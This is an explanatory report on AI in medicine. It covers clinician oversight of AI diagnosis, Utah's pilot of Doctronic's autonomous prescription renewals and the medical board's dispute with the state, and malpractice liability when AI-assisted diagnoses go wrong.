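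Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the AI's advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought 716 of these 1,000 decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. The AI was reviewing the officers' work, and they left much of its good advice unused. Dratsch measured the opposite mistake, automation bias, in mammography, and the same doctor can make both.

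The trial was too small to detect rare harms. There were 14 deaths or hospital admissions in the AI group and 17 in the other, and the researchers were told they would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such events. But the AI cost about four US cents per patient and did not lengthen the consultation, so it may be worth having in a clinic that can't call a senior doctor, even if its benefit is small.

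### Skills that review depends on

As doctors gain experience with AI, they can come to catch a larger or smaller share of its errors. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the studies behind Vaccaro's review and attributes their discouraging result partly to experiments designed with too little attention to how people learn. A doctor who found out each week which of her corrections had been right might get much better at choosing when to overrule the AI. The reviewers of AMIE's drafts had no practice with this kind of feedback.

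On the other hand, epocrates reports a concern that regular use of AI may erode the skills doctors need to supervise it. If the doctor's correction rate in the example above fell from 30% to 15%, she would fix 18 errors per 1,000 patients instead of 36, and she would introduce more errors than she fixed if she changed more than 2% of the right answers to wrong ones. She would probably not notice the change, because she would still be reading every case and signing every note.

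AI may weaken the diagnostic skills of the next generation of doctors more than those of the present one. Clinicians in Boston praised AMIE's summaries by comparing them to those of a third-year medical student, but students learn to diagnose by taking histories and finding out later what they failed to ask. If AI takes most of the histories, medical schools will have to arrange that practice deliberately. Hospitals will also have to let some doctors reach an opinion before they see the AI's, as ScreenTrustCAD did with mammograms, though both measures will use up some of the time AI was meant to save.

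### What Parsons and Rodman would keep for clinicians

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard think doctors are for more than checking answers, which is the role all of this gives them. Rodman helped lead the AMIE study with real patients, so he is hardly a sceptic about the technology's abilities. In a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, described in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), he and Parsons accept that AI can match or beat doctors at diagnosing from written cases, but argue that two things remain with clinicians however accurate it becomes.

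Choosing a treatment requires weighing the patient's circumstances. A diagnosis can be correct or incorrect, but a treatment plan involves choosing which risks this patient should accept. Guidelines rest on trials whose participants often differ from the patient, who may have several illnesses or care about something the trial did not measure. Parsons and Rodman therefore think that departing from the technically correct answer "is often good medicine".

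Suppose the CT scan of the woman with the cough shows a small nodule, and an AI correctly estimates a 10% chance of cancer. A biopsy now might catch a cancer early, but it could also puncture her lung. She could instead wait three months for another scan, which is safer if the nodule is harmless. She looks after a husband with dementia and dreads a stay in hospital, but her sister died of lung cancer and she is hardly sleeping. The estimate is useful, and a better AI might refine it to 8%, but she can't choose between the biopsy and the wait from that number alone.

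Someone also has to answer for the outcome when a doctor departs from the guideline, and Parsons and Rodman think that knowing this changes how the doctor decides. A clinician who will have to face the patient again weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". They add that a clinician really owns the outcome only when they still reason about the decision and have a stake in how it turns out.

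A doctor who approves AMIE's drafts between other appointments may not meet that condition. She has a stake in the outcome because her name is on the drafts, but she may not have reasoned about any of them. Parsons and Rodman give good grounds for having a clinician discuss the nodule with the patient, but much weaker grounds for requiring a signature on every AI diagnosis, particularly if the signer has no time to think.

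### The case for letting AI act alone

Emanuel, who co-wrote *The End of Radiology?*, makes the opposite case in a *JAMA* viewpoint written with the Khoslas. They forecast that AI alone will do better at taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing by guidelines and managing chronic disease. According to epocrates, their evidence includes a test in which an OpenAI model put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while internal medicine physicians did so 15.9% of the time on some of the same cases. In 159 simulated consultations, AMIE prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of cases and primary care physicians in 37%. Ten years after *The End of Radiology?*, the viewpoint exempts only radiology, where Emanuel and the Khoslas think doctors and AI still work best together.

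The strongest part of this case is the evidence that doctors are poor judges of when to trust AI. If review adds nothing to accuracy, requiring it makes patients wait for a doctor who will not improve their care. The wait does the most harm where doctors are scarce. Agweyu and colleagues note that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians for every 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Many people in the region who could not use AI alone would have no doctor to see instead.

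Supporters of autonomous AI can also answer Parsons and Rodman. The choice between a biopsy and a second scan should depend on the patient's values, not the doctor's. An AI can ask about those values without hurrying, and some of the patients in Boston found AMIE less intimidating than a clinician. Accountability doesn't require a doctor to have made the decision. The maker of IDx-DR accepts liability for what its software gets wrong, so a company can have something to lose. Researchers could measure whether a personal stake improves decisions. Vedadi and colleagues told their reviewers to act as if they were responsible for the patient, and the reviewers' edits still made more diagnoses worse than better, though pretending to be responsible is a weak test of how real responsibility affects decisions.

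I find these replies persuasive about diagnosis and less so about treatment. AMIE had a large advantage over doctors in simulated prescribing but not with real patients, for whom its plans were about as safe as the clinicians' and less practical. The two studies differ in many ways, but nearly all of the viewpoint's evidence comes from written cases and simulations, which leave out the circumstances that make a plan impractical. Newer models may close the gap. A company's liability is also narrower than the accountability Parsons and Rodman describe, because the company can pay for a missed cancer but won't be with the woman when the second scan shows that waiting was a mistake.

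None of these studies let AI treat patients with no professional involved, so they cannot show that doing so is safe. A fair test would take a narrow task for which the AI is already at least as good as doctors, randomly assign patients to AI alone or to AI with a doctor's review, and count serious harms in both groups. Patients would need someone to contact if the AI's answer seemed wrong. Utah has already allowed an AI to renew some prescriptions without a doctor, although the state's medical board objected.

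## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals and the medical board's objection

In January 2026 Utah announced that an AI made by the company Doctronic would handle requests to renew prescriptions, and the state's Medical Licensing Board objected. A renewal follows a diagnosis that a clinician has already made, so the AI does not have to make the original diagnosis. But the patient may need to be reassessed, because illnesses change and drugs cause problems of their own. Suppose the woman with the cough lives in Utah and takes lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug known for causing a dry cough. When she asks for more tablets, somebody has to judge whether the drug explains her cough or whether she needs a scan. The dispute is about whether that reassessment requires a licensed person.

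### What the state waived

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement", which the Utah Code defines as an agreement that permits a company to use AI despite a law that might impede that use. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, such an agreement adjusts a rule for one product for a limited, supervised period.

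The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms of Doctronic's trial. Despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. For 12 months, the AI may authorise prescription renewals for Utah residents, and the state's Division of Professional Licensing will not enforce certain rules on unlawful conduct, including those against practising without a licence.

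1. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old prescription label.
2. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network with records of the drugs that pharmacies have dispensed.
3. It asks why she takes the drug, whether it is working, what side effects she has noticed, what else she takes and whether her health has changed.
4. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to her pharmacy.
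5. If the case is complicated or the information conflicts, it passes the request to a doctor.

The AI may renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including statins, antidepressants and contraceptives. It may not start a patient on a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid. Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with AI, how their data will be used and how to complain to the state. A patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and a pharmacist who doubts a renewal can refer it to a doctor.

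The agreement also protects Doctronic's doctors. The state will not discipline a doctor who has no contact with the patient and relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber". Once doctors stop approving each renewal, a prescription could carry the name of a doctor who took no part in the decision.

### From every renewal to a sample

In January, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) emphasised the autonomy of Doctronic's system. It called the system the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills and did not mention that doctors would at first approve every one. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported a check by doctors but described it differently from the agreement. The state offices gave a third description of the check in April, in the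 Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026).

| | Becker's Hospital Review, January 2026 | Agreement, signed October 2025 | State's letter, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors review before issue | First 250 prescriptions in each class of drug | First 250 patients | Every renewal, until the system has shown consistent safety |
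| Doctors review after issue | Not mentioned | All renewals for the next 1,000 patients | Soon after issue |
| Doctors review a sample | Not mentioned | 5–10% of renewals each month | Random sample |

The drug list has at least nine classes, so reviewing 250 prescriptions in each would mean at least 2,250 checks before the AI acted alone. The agreement requires 250 patients in total, and few of them might take a blood thinner or any other drug that can do serious harm.

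The April letter improves on the agreement by making each step depend on safety as well as numbers. But it gives no figure for "consistent safety", and the agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often doctors agree with the AI but sets no pass mark. On Liu and Liu's scale, the system is at A2 while a doctor approves each renewal and moves to A3 when doctors start reviewing renewals after they have gone out.

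### The board's letter and the state's reply

On 20 April 2026, eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. They wrote that every refill "requires reassessment and clinical decision-making", because someone has to adjust doses, watch for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without this, a patient may stay on outdated treatment for years. They also complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live.

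The state offices replied the next day that the AI does carry out a medical assessment, covering side effects, interactions, allergies and whether the drug is still working. Both sides therefore accept that patients need reassessment, but the board's letter does not explain why a person has to do it. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, came closer to an explanation in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*. When a patient mentions a headache or a rash at a renewal, he said, a clinician works out whether the drug or something else is responsible. This is a small act of diagnosis, and Doctronic's AI is supposed to pass such cases to a doctor. That would protect the woman on lisinopril if she reported her cough, but she might not think to mention it, since she has no reason to connect it with her blood pressure tablets.

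The board also described current practice generously. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) reports that doctors covering for a colleague often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, though it notes that national data on this are limited. Utah pharmacists may already dispense an emergency supply of many drugs, for up to 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, without asking the prescriber. The board wrote that refills require "physician authorization", yet three of the eleven signatories were physician assistants, who can also prescribe. The board was doing boundary work in Gieryn's sense, treating the limits on who may authorize refills as fixed although Utah has changed them before.

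The state refused to suspend the trial on the grounds that doctors were still approving every renewal. That is a good answer to the claim that patients were in danger in April, but it does not address the board's main objection, which was to letting the AI act alone, as the trial is meant to lead to. Neither letter specified what evidence would justify that step.

The state offices reminded members that the medical board is advisory and that letters like theirs should come out of public meetings. The board had accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override patient safety, and the offices denied any interest in a company's success. There is no evidence that money drove the decision, but fostering innovation is one of the AI office's three official objectives, and its January news release read much like an advertisement for Doctronic.

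The board's complaint that it was not consulted is harder to dismiss, because the state had more than two months to ask it between signing the agreement and announcing it. The state did consult several medical professionals, who had some drugs removed from the list.

### Missing records and riskier drugs

In a memorandum two weeks later, the AI office addressed another criticism, that the AI cannot access a patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but not a blood test, a blood pressure reading or a hospital doctor's note to stop a drug. The office accepted that the missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the trial covers.

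The office nevertheless decided against requiring the full record. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict rule would exclude many of them. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and note why any decline. Without the AI, someone with no doctor may run out of tablets, just as patients without access to IDx-DR often get no eye examination.

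The office argued that a full record would add little safety because the drug list already excludes the medicines for which such a record matters most. Its own memorandum gives reason to doubt this. The memorandum names metformin, a diabetes drug, as one for which kidney tests are relevant, and metformin is on the list. The office also proposed requiring recent laboratory results for four other drugs on the list: two blood thinners; clopidogrel, which stops blood cells from clumping; and chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. For the blood thinners and clopidogrel, the AI would have to ask about signs of bleeding before each renewal and send any patient who reported one to a doctor. The office wanted flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, removed from the list.

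These are sensible changes, and they followed public criticism from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards. If the office had asked the boards before the launch, it would probably have started with a safer list.

The office weighed these risks against the harm done when patients stop taking their drugs, which it links to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. That figure covers people who stop for any reason, including cost and forgetfulness, so quicker renewals could prevent only some of the deaths. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a progress page from about three months into the trial, acknowledges that the office does not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

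### The first five months

In May the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget reported that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that all the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and that the first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. Otherwise, that doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended it. The 99.2% figure in press reports comes from an earlier company study of 500 urgent care cases, not the renewal trial, and measures how often the AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's.

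At these rates, 1,000 requests would divide like this.

| What the AI did | What the doctors thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | First doctor wanted more information, second found it appropriate | 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither found it appropriate on the information collected | 22 |
| Passed the request to a doctor | Agreed that it needed one | 193 |
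| Passed the request to a doctor | Thought the AI too cautious | 87 |

The 97% is biased upward because only disputed cases got a second opinion, which could only raise the rate. If second doctors had also reviewed the 655 undisputed renewals and doubted one in twenty, there would have been another 33 disputes. The 91% is the better figure, but the doctors judged each case from what the AI had collected, so they could easily miss a problem it had not asked about. They had also seen the AI's recommendation, which risks automation bias.

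Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but does not give its size. If the agreement's limit of 250 patients for this phase still applied, and each patient made one request, the AI recommended at most about 180 renewals. Even if none of the 180 had been dangerous, the true rate of dangerous renewals could be as high as one in 60.

The state's progress page reports no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic rated the risk in disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. An outside firm that tried to make the system misbehave found potential weaknesses, but the AI office concluded that the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely and that the system firmly blocks the dispensing of controlled drugs.

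The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, wrote to the board in June that agreement rates alone do not establish safety. It asked for independent, peer-reviewed research into whether the AI misses important problems, wrongly approves or refuses renewals, or serves some groups of patients worse than others. It urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until that research is done. The College's letter is more useful than the board's because the College named evidence that could settle the question. However, the College has not committed to accepting the answer, since it also wrote that AI should support clinicians' decisions and never replace them.

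Adam Oskowitz, a physician and one of Doctronic's two founders, told Politico in January that the system was "infinitely safer than a human doctor". No results from the trial support that claim. Matt Pavelle, the other founder, has since called the drug list very conservative, and hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss once the system has proved safe. Oskowitz also told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests, since doctors had found many of its referrals too cautious. That would save work, but it would probably let through more renewals that a doctor would have questioned. The results from the first five months would also no longer describe the system in use.

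### The pilots that followed

Fierce Healthcare reported that doctors were still approving every Doctronic renewal about seven months after the launch, and that the company would check only 10% of cases in the next phase. The agreement requires doctors to review them all. Its 12 months ended in late October 2026, and it allows one extension of up to a year.

The board has gained influence since April. The AI office set up a joint working group with it and started an independent evaluation of Doctronic's figures. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, the State of Utah asks members to help assess about 40 new proposals. According to the slides, the state removed one drug from Doctronic's list, though HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports two.

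On 5 October the state announced three more pilots, which Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes. August AI will renew prescriptions much as Doctronic does, and the other two pilots go further.

Nolla Health's app scores acne from photographs of a patient's face and chooses among eight creams and gels, including for patients who have never had a prescription. Doctors approve the prescriptions for the first 100 patients, review those for the next 400 afterwards, and then check at least 10% each month. Nolla met the board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician the board chose will oversee the reviews. Unlike Doctronic's agreement, Nolla's sets a pass mark for moving to the next phase. The AI must agree with the reviewing doctors at least 95% of the time and never miss a case that it should have sent straight to a doctor.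 Doctronic would miss the 95% mark with its 91% figure but meet it with its 97% figure, so regulators need to decide in advance how they will count agreement.

Expect Fitness, which treats pelvic floor problems in women, comes closest to diagnosis. Its AI assigns each patient a diagnosis code based on a questionnaire, then uses the code to draft an exercise plan. At first, licensed physical therapists will review the plans. If the code is wrong, for example because an infection is causing the patient's pain, the plan can still match the code, so a therapist who checks only the plan could miss the more serious error.

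Utah had already approved a trial of Dentacor's software, which helps make dental diagnoses from X-rays (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). In *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, Bruce (2026) reports another pilot from the company Legion and says that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. According to Holland & Knight, the health systems' agreements are for future pilots.

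### Permission from a state and from the FDA

UpDoc, the insulin-dosing system, got its permission from the FDA. It adjusts doses under a clinician who has chosen to delegate that patient's insulin and has set limits on what the system may do. No clinician makes these decisions for a Doctronic patient, although Doctronic's AI seems more cautious because it is never allowed to change a dose. The original doctor may even have let the prescription run out on purpose so that the patient would come back for a blood test, and Surescripts would not show that.

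The two kinds of permission also answer different questions. When the FDA clears a device, it decides whether the maker's evidence is good enough for the product's intended use, and the clearance applies throughout the country. It does not decide who may practise medicine, which is a matter for the states. Utah decided only that it would not enforce some of its own licensing rules against one company. The agreement states that it is not "an endorsement or approval" of Doctronic's technology, and either side can end it at any time. In return, the state gets monthly reports on the AI's decisions and complaints from patients, so it can watch for problems in use. (Staged authorisation in the UK is covered with the UK Commission.)

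Utah cannot waive federal law, including the FDA's authority over devices. Doctronic could hardly claim the exemption for decision support, since its AI deals directly with patients. In January the FDA declined to comment on the trial, saying it was outside the agency's remit. By July the agency had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, although Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) notes that federal law technically does not allow AI to handle prescriptions. Lowell Schiller, formerly the FDA's chief lawyer, compared the situation to medical marijuana, where the agency has deferred to the states, but said the FDA could still step in.

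Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, said its approach was "to just take care of our side" and leave the FDA to work out its own. Each authority can reasonably explain the limits of its role, but neither required the evidence that a medical device normally needs before the trial began. Patients depend instead on the experts Utah consulted and on doctors' reviews during the trial.

### Insurance for the AI's mistakes

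Doctronic has taken out malpractice insurance for the AI, which reportedly holds the system to the same standard as a physician. Such insurance pays when the company is legally responsible for an injury, but it does not create that responsibility. A patient harmed by a bad renewal would still have to show that the AI's decision fell short of the required standard and caused her injury. If she did, the policy would make it more likely that a young company could pay her, up to the policy's limit.

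It is uncertain whether a court would hold the company responsible. The doctor who signs a prescription normally answers for it, but Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health law, told Marketplace (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026) that courts have not settled who answers for the AI, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

Doctronic's terms of service made a claim even harder. The company had insured itself against malpractice claims, but the terms that the AI office reviewed for its May memorandum stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that using the service created no doctor–patient relationship. They also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Doctronic charged $4 per renewal, so a patient would have needed more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the cap above $200.

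The office proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals in the trial. The state's slides for the board list updated terms on liability among the improvements since the launch. The agreement had always left patients' legal remedies intact, but a patient who had read the terms could easily have concluded that suing was pointless. The notices that Doctronic must give before a renewal include instructions for complaining to the state but don't mention that patients can seek compensation.

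## Who is liable when a diagnosis made with AI is wrong

A patient who sues over a missed diagnosis has to show that somebody is legally responsible. Her chances depend on what the software found and what the doctor did about it. Suppose a woman with a cough had a small lung cancer on her CT scan, and nobody treated it for 14 months, by which time it had spread. The hospital's software for detecting lung nodules could have been right or wrong about the scan, and the radiologist could have followed or overruled it.

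| What happened | Who might be liable | What the patient must prove |
|---|---|---|
| The software marked the nodule and the radiologist reported it, but nobody acted on the report | The hospital or GP, in negligence | A competent clinician would have acted, and this would have changed her outcome |
| The software marked the nodule and the radiologist dismissed it | The radiologist or hospital, in negligence | A competent radiologist would not have dismissed it, and earlier treatment would have changed her outcome |
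| The software marked nothing and the radiologist agreed | The radiologist or hospital, in negligence; the maker, in negligence or product liability | A competent radiologist would have seen the nodule, or the software was defective; in either case, earlier treatment would have changed her outcome |
| The software marked nothing, but the radiologist saw the nodule and reported it | Nobody, for the reading | Nothing, because the radiologist found the cancer |

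Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product, usually even if the manufacturer was careful.

### What the patient must prove

In England and the United States, a patient who claims negligence must show that the doctor probably fell below the standard of care and that this probably caused the injury. Under the English case *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must be logically defensible, so a judge can reject even a common practice. American courts generally ask what a competent doctor in the same specialty would have done, and juries may decide after hearing experts from both sides.

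Overruling software is not negligent in itself. Radiologists in the MASAI trial overruled most of the software's strongest warnings and still found more cancers than radiologists without it. The woman would need an expert to say that no competent radiologist would have dismissed this mark.

A doctor who agrees with the software can still be liable. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that English law should normally regard a doctor as reasonable if she relied on a system endorsed by a body such as NICE. But the doctor has less protection if she used the system outside its intended purpose, or if the patient's history or other tests contradicted its result.

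Proving that the mistake caused harm can be harder than proving the mistake. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a GP wrongly told a man that a lump was harmless, and the delay reduced his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, rejected his claim because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment. In England, the woman could win full compensation if delay cut her chance of a cure from 60% to 30%, but she would get nothing for the lost chance if it fell from 45% to 15%, although the loss is 30 percentage points in both cases. Some US states compensate patients for the lost chance itself.

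In England the patient would normally sue the NHS trust that employs the radiologist, and the trust would pay any compensation. Many US hospital doctors are independent contractors with their own insurance, but a hospital can still be liable if it presented the doctor as its own. A hospital might also be negligent if it chose software without checking how well the software worked. Courts have yet to decide how much checking they expect, and a small hospital may be unable to do much.

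In a claim against the maker, a missed cancer does not prove that the software was defective. Software with a sensitivity of 90% misses one cancer in ten even when it works as advertised. The woman would also need to show, for example, that the maker could have used a safer design or that it failed to warn that the software is less accurate for patients like her.

American courts have mostly been reluctant to apply product liability to healthcare software, reasoning that it only advises the doctor, who makes the decision. That argument would be hard to apply to IDx-DR, whose maker accepts liability anyway. Liability also depends on the kind of FDA review a product has had. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the FDA's strictest process, blocks state-law claims that challenge a device's safety. Most AI devices have instead gone through a process called 510(k), in which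 the FDA mainly checks whether a device is equivalent to one already on sale. Patients can generally still sue over devices cleared this way.

In England, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for harm caused by products that are less safe than people are entitled to expect. The Act defines a product as goods or electricity, so it is unclear whether software that a hospital downloads counts. A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis could sue the producer for negligence instead, but she would have to show what it did wrong, and most of the evidence would be in the producer's private code and data.

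There is very little case law on AI-assisted diagnosis to resolve these points, so Berz argues from older disputes, such as one about an employer that failed to measure noise. Many claims also settle before a court rules. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (2016) cites the radiologist Leonard Berlin's figures on how long earlier technologies took to reach the courts in Cook County, Illinois. The first lawsuit came more than ten years after ultrasound was introduced, eight years after CT and four years after MRI.

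### How potential jurors judge the doctor

Courts have decided few cases about diagnoses made with AI, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. Their answers matter more in the United States, where juries can decide malpractice claims, than in England, where judges decide almost all clinical negligence claims without a jury.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes an experiment with a representative sample of about 2,000 US adults. Each read one of four stories about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as high, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient came to harm in every story. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating meant less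 risk of liability. The researchers analysed 1,356 answers after excluding people who failed comprehension checks or otherwise did not qualify.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The study included doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

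| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, repeat | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

These results give doctors a clear incentive to accept the AI's advice when it recommends standard care. If it recommends something unusual, rejecting the advice does not protect them from liability. Some legal scholars had expected doctors to be safest if they kept to standard care whatever the AI recommended.

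In every story, the doctor either accepted wrong advice or rejected advice that would have been right. Participants tended to be more forgiving of the doctors who accepted wrong advice. Among US adults, the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.9 points to 0.7 between the two experiments. Attitudes may have changed, but the researchers also worded the question slightly differently. Neither experiment included the competing expert witnesses a real jury would hear, and both concerned a treatment rather than a diagnosis.

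In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested a situation closer to the woman's case. They asked 1,334 US adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The scenarios differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong.

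Participants judged the radiologist most harshly when the AI had found what she missed. AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by a company that sells such software, reports that 72.9% judged against her in that case. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein said that missing something the AI had found could be legally worse than missing it without AI. According to notes for the podcast *Code & Cure*, the radiologist gained little protection when the AI had missed the same thing.

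A radiologist who wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has a reason to report everything the software marks, which would lead to unnecessary scans and biopsies for some patients. She has much less reason to relax when the software marks nothing, which is good for patients. Hospitals may unintentionally strengthen the incentive to report every mark. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some keep a permanent record of the AI's findings with the images. Long before AI, Berlin warned that jurors find it hard to excuse a radiologist for missing an abnormality once somebody has pointed it out to them, and a saved mark shows them where it is.

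AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants judged the radiologist less severely when they were told the AI's error rates. Those rates are relevant evidence. If only 8% of a program's alarms are correct, as in the example with 2,000 patients, a radiologist has to dismiss most of them to do her job properly. A juror who sees only the correct alarm she dismissed cannot tell how reasonable it was to dismiss it.

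The same team has since tested whether the way a radiologist works with AI affects how jurors judge a missed diagnosis. In the study, described in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, nearly 300 mock jurors considered a missed brain bleed that left a patient with irreversible damage. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in her duty when she had read the scan once, compared with 53% when she had read it twice. She reached the same wrong conclusion both times, so the second reading helped her defence but not the patient. A hospital that adopts double reading to avoid lawsuits should check that the second reading also finds more disease. AJMC (2026) notes that it is unknown whether a second reading reduces liability when the AI has also missed the abnormality.

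### Whether better software creates a duty to use it

The mock jurors were judging doctors who already had AI, but as software improves, patients may also sue doctors who did not use it. *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) predicted that US malpractice law would eventually require AI in diagnosis, because courts would treat using it as the standard of care once it clearly diagnosed better than doctors.

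If the law pressures doctors to defer to software, they could lose the skill to notice when it fails, and later software would increasingly learn from diagnoses made by earlier software. One proposal is to change the law so that doctors keep a meaningful part in diagnosis.

Their prediction has some precedent. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington State Supreme Court held ophthalmologists liable for not giving a 32-year-old woman a simple glaucoma test, although the profession did not then routinely test people under 40. But that decision was unusual. Many US states protect a doctor who follows the practice of a respectable minority of the profession, which would shield those who were slow to adopt AI.

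Berz reaches a different conclusion about English law, arguing that better average accuracy cannot by itself create a duty to use AI. Her main reasons are that a doctor often cannot tell how likely the software is to be wrong about a particular patient, whose group may have been rare in the training data, and that software more accurate than the average doctor may not be more accurate than the doctor using it. A rule based on averages could also improve results overall while making them worse for a minority.

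In her scheme, a duty to use a system can arise only under three conditions.

1. A regulator has approved the system for this use.
2. A body such as NICE or a medical royal college has endorsed it.
3. Doctors can find out beforehand what it is for, what data it learned from and where it performs badly.

A doctor who did not use such a system would then have to explain why. Sufficient reasons would include that the hospital did not have it, that the patient fell outside its intended use, or that the patient refused it, but general unease would not be enough. A doctor could have a duty to follow a particular result only if the system also showed in clinical terms why it reached that result, for example by highlighting the part of the scan that influenced it.

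Her weakest argument is the one based on the individual doctor's skill. She herself explains that English negligence law compares a doctor with a reasonably competent colleague so that courts need not assess each defendant's personal ability. An excellent radiologist's skill might show that the software would have made no difference to a particular patient, but it is a poor reason to deny that a duty exists.

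The requirement for an explanation is also questionable, as the Duke team's comparison with blood tests suggests. Under it, a doctor could ignore software that was very accurate on similar patients but could not give reasons, and a patient harmed as a result would have no claim on that ground. Berz's case for requiring endorsement is stronger, because a public body can examine evidence that no individual doctor has time to read. NICE's recommendation of DERM is temporary and conditional, so it would be a weak basis for such a duty.

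Berz and Froomkin's team both want doctors to keep using their own judgement, but they disagree about whether existing law will let them. The experiments give Froomkin's team some support, because potential jurors already tend to penalise doctors for rejecting advice that turns out to be right. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* likewise warns that fear of lawsuits could push doctors to defer to AI against their own judgement. A formal duty may therefore influence doctors less than what they think a jury will do.

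### Whether clinicians absorb the blame

Elish, who also studied Duke's Sepsis Watch, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human operators of an automated system can take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. This protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447.

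Lawton and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. They object to arrangements in which the clinician only checks the AI's recommendation, because she is then legally responsible for something she neither fully understands nor controls. The doctor who approves AMIE's drafts between appointments would be in that position.

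Many clinicians expect to be blamed. In the studies Kuo and colleagues reviewed, many participants thought it clear that clinicians would stay liable, which would give patients "someone to sue". They were mostly predicting, and the prospect made some clinicians anxious. One radiographer wondered, "do I blame the robot, or can I blame the hospital". A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* expected that the person liable was "still going to be the doctor".

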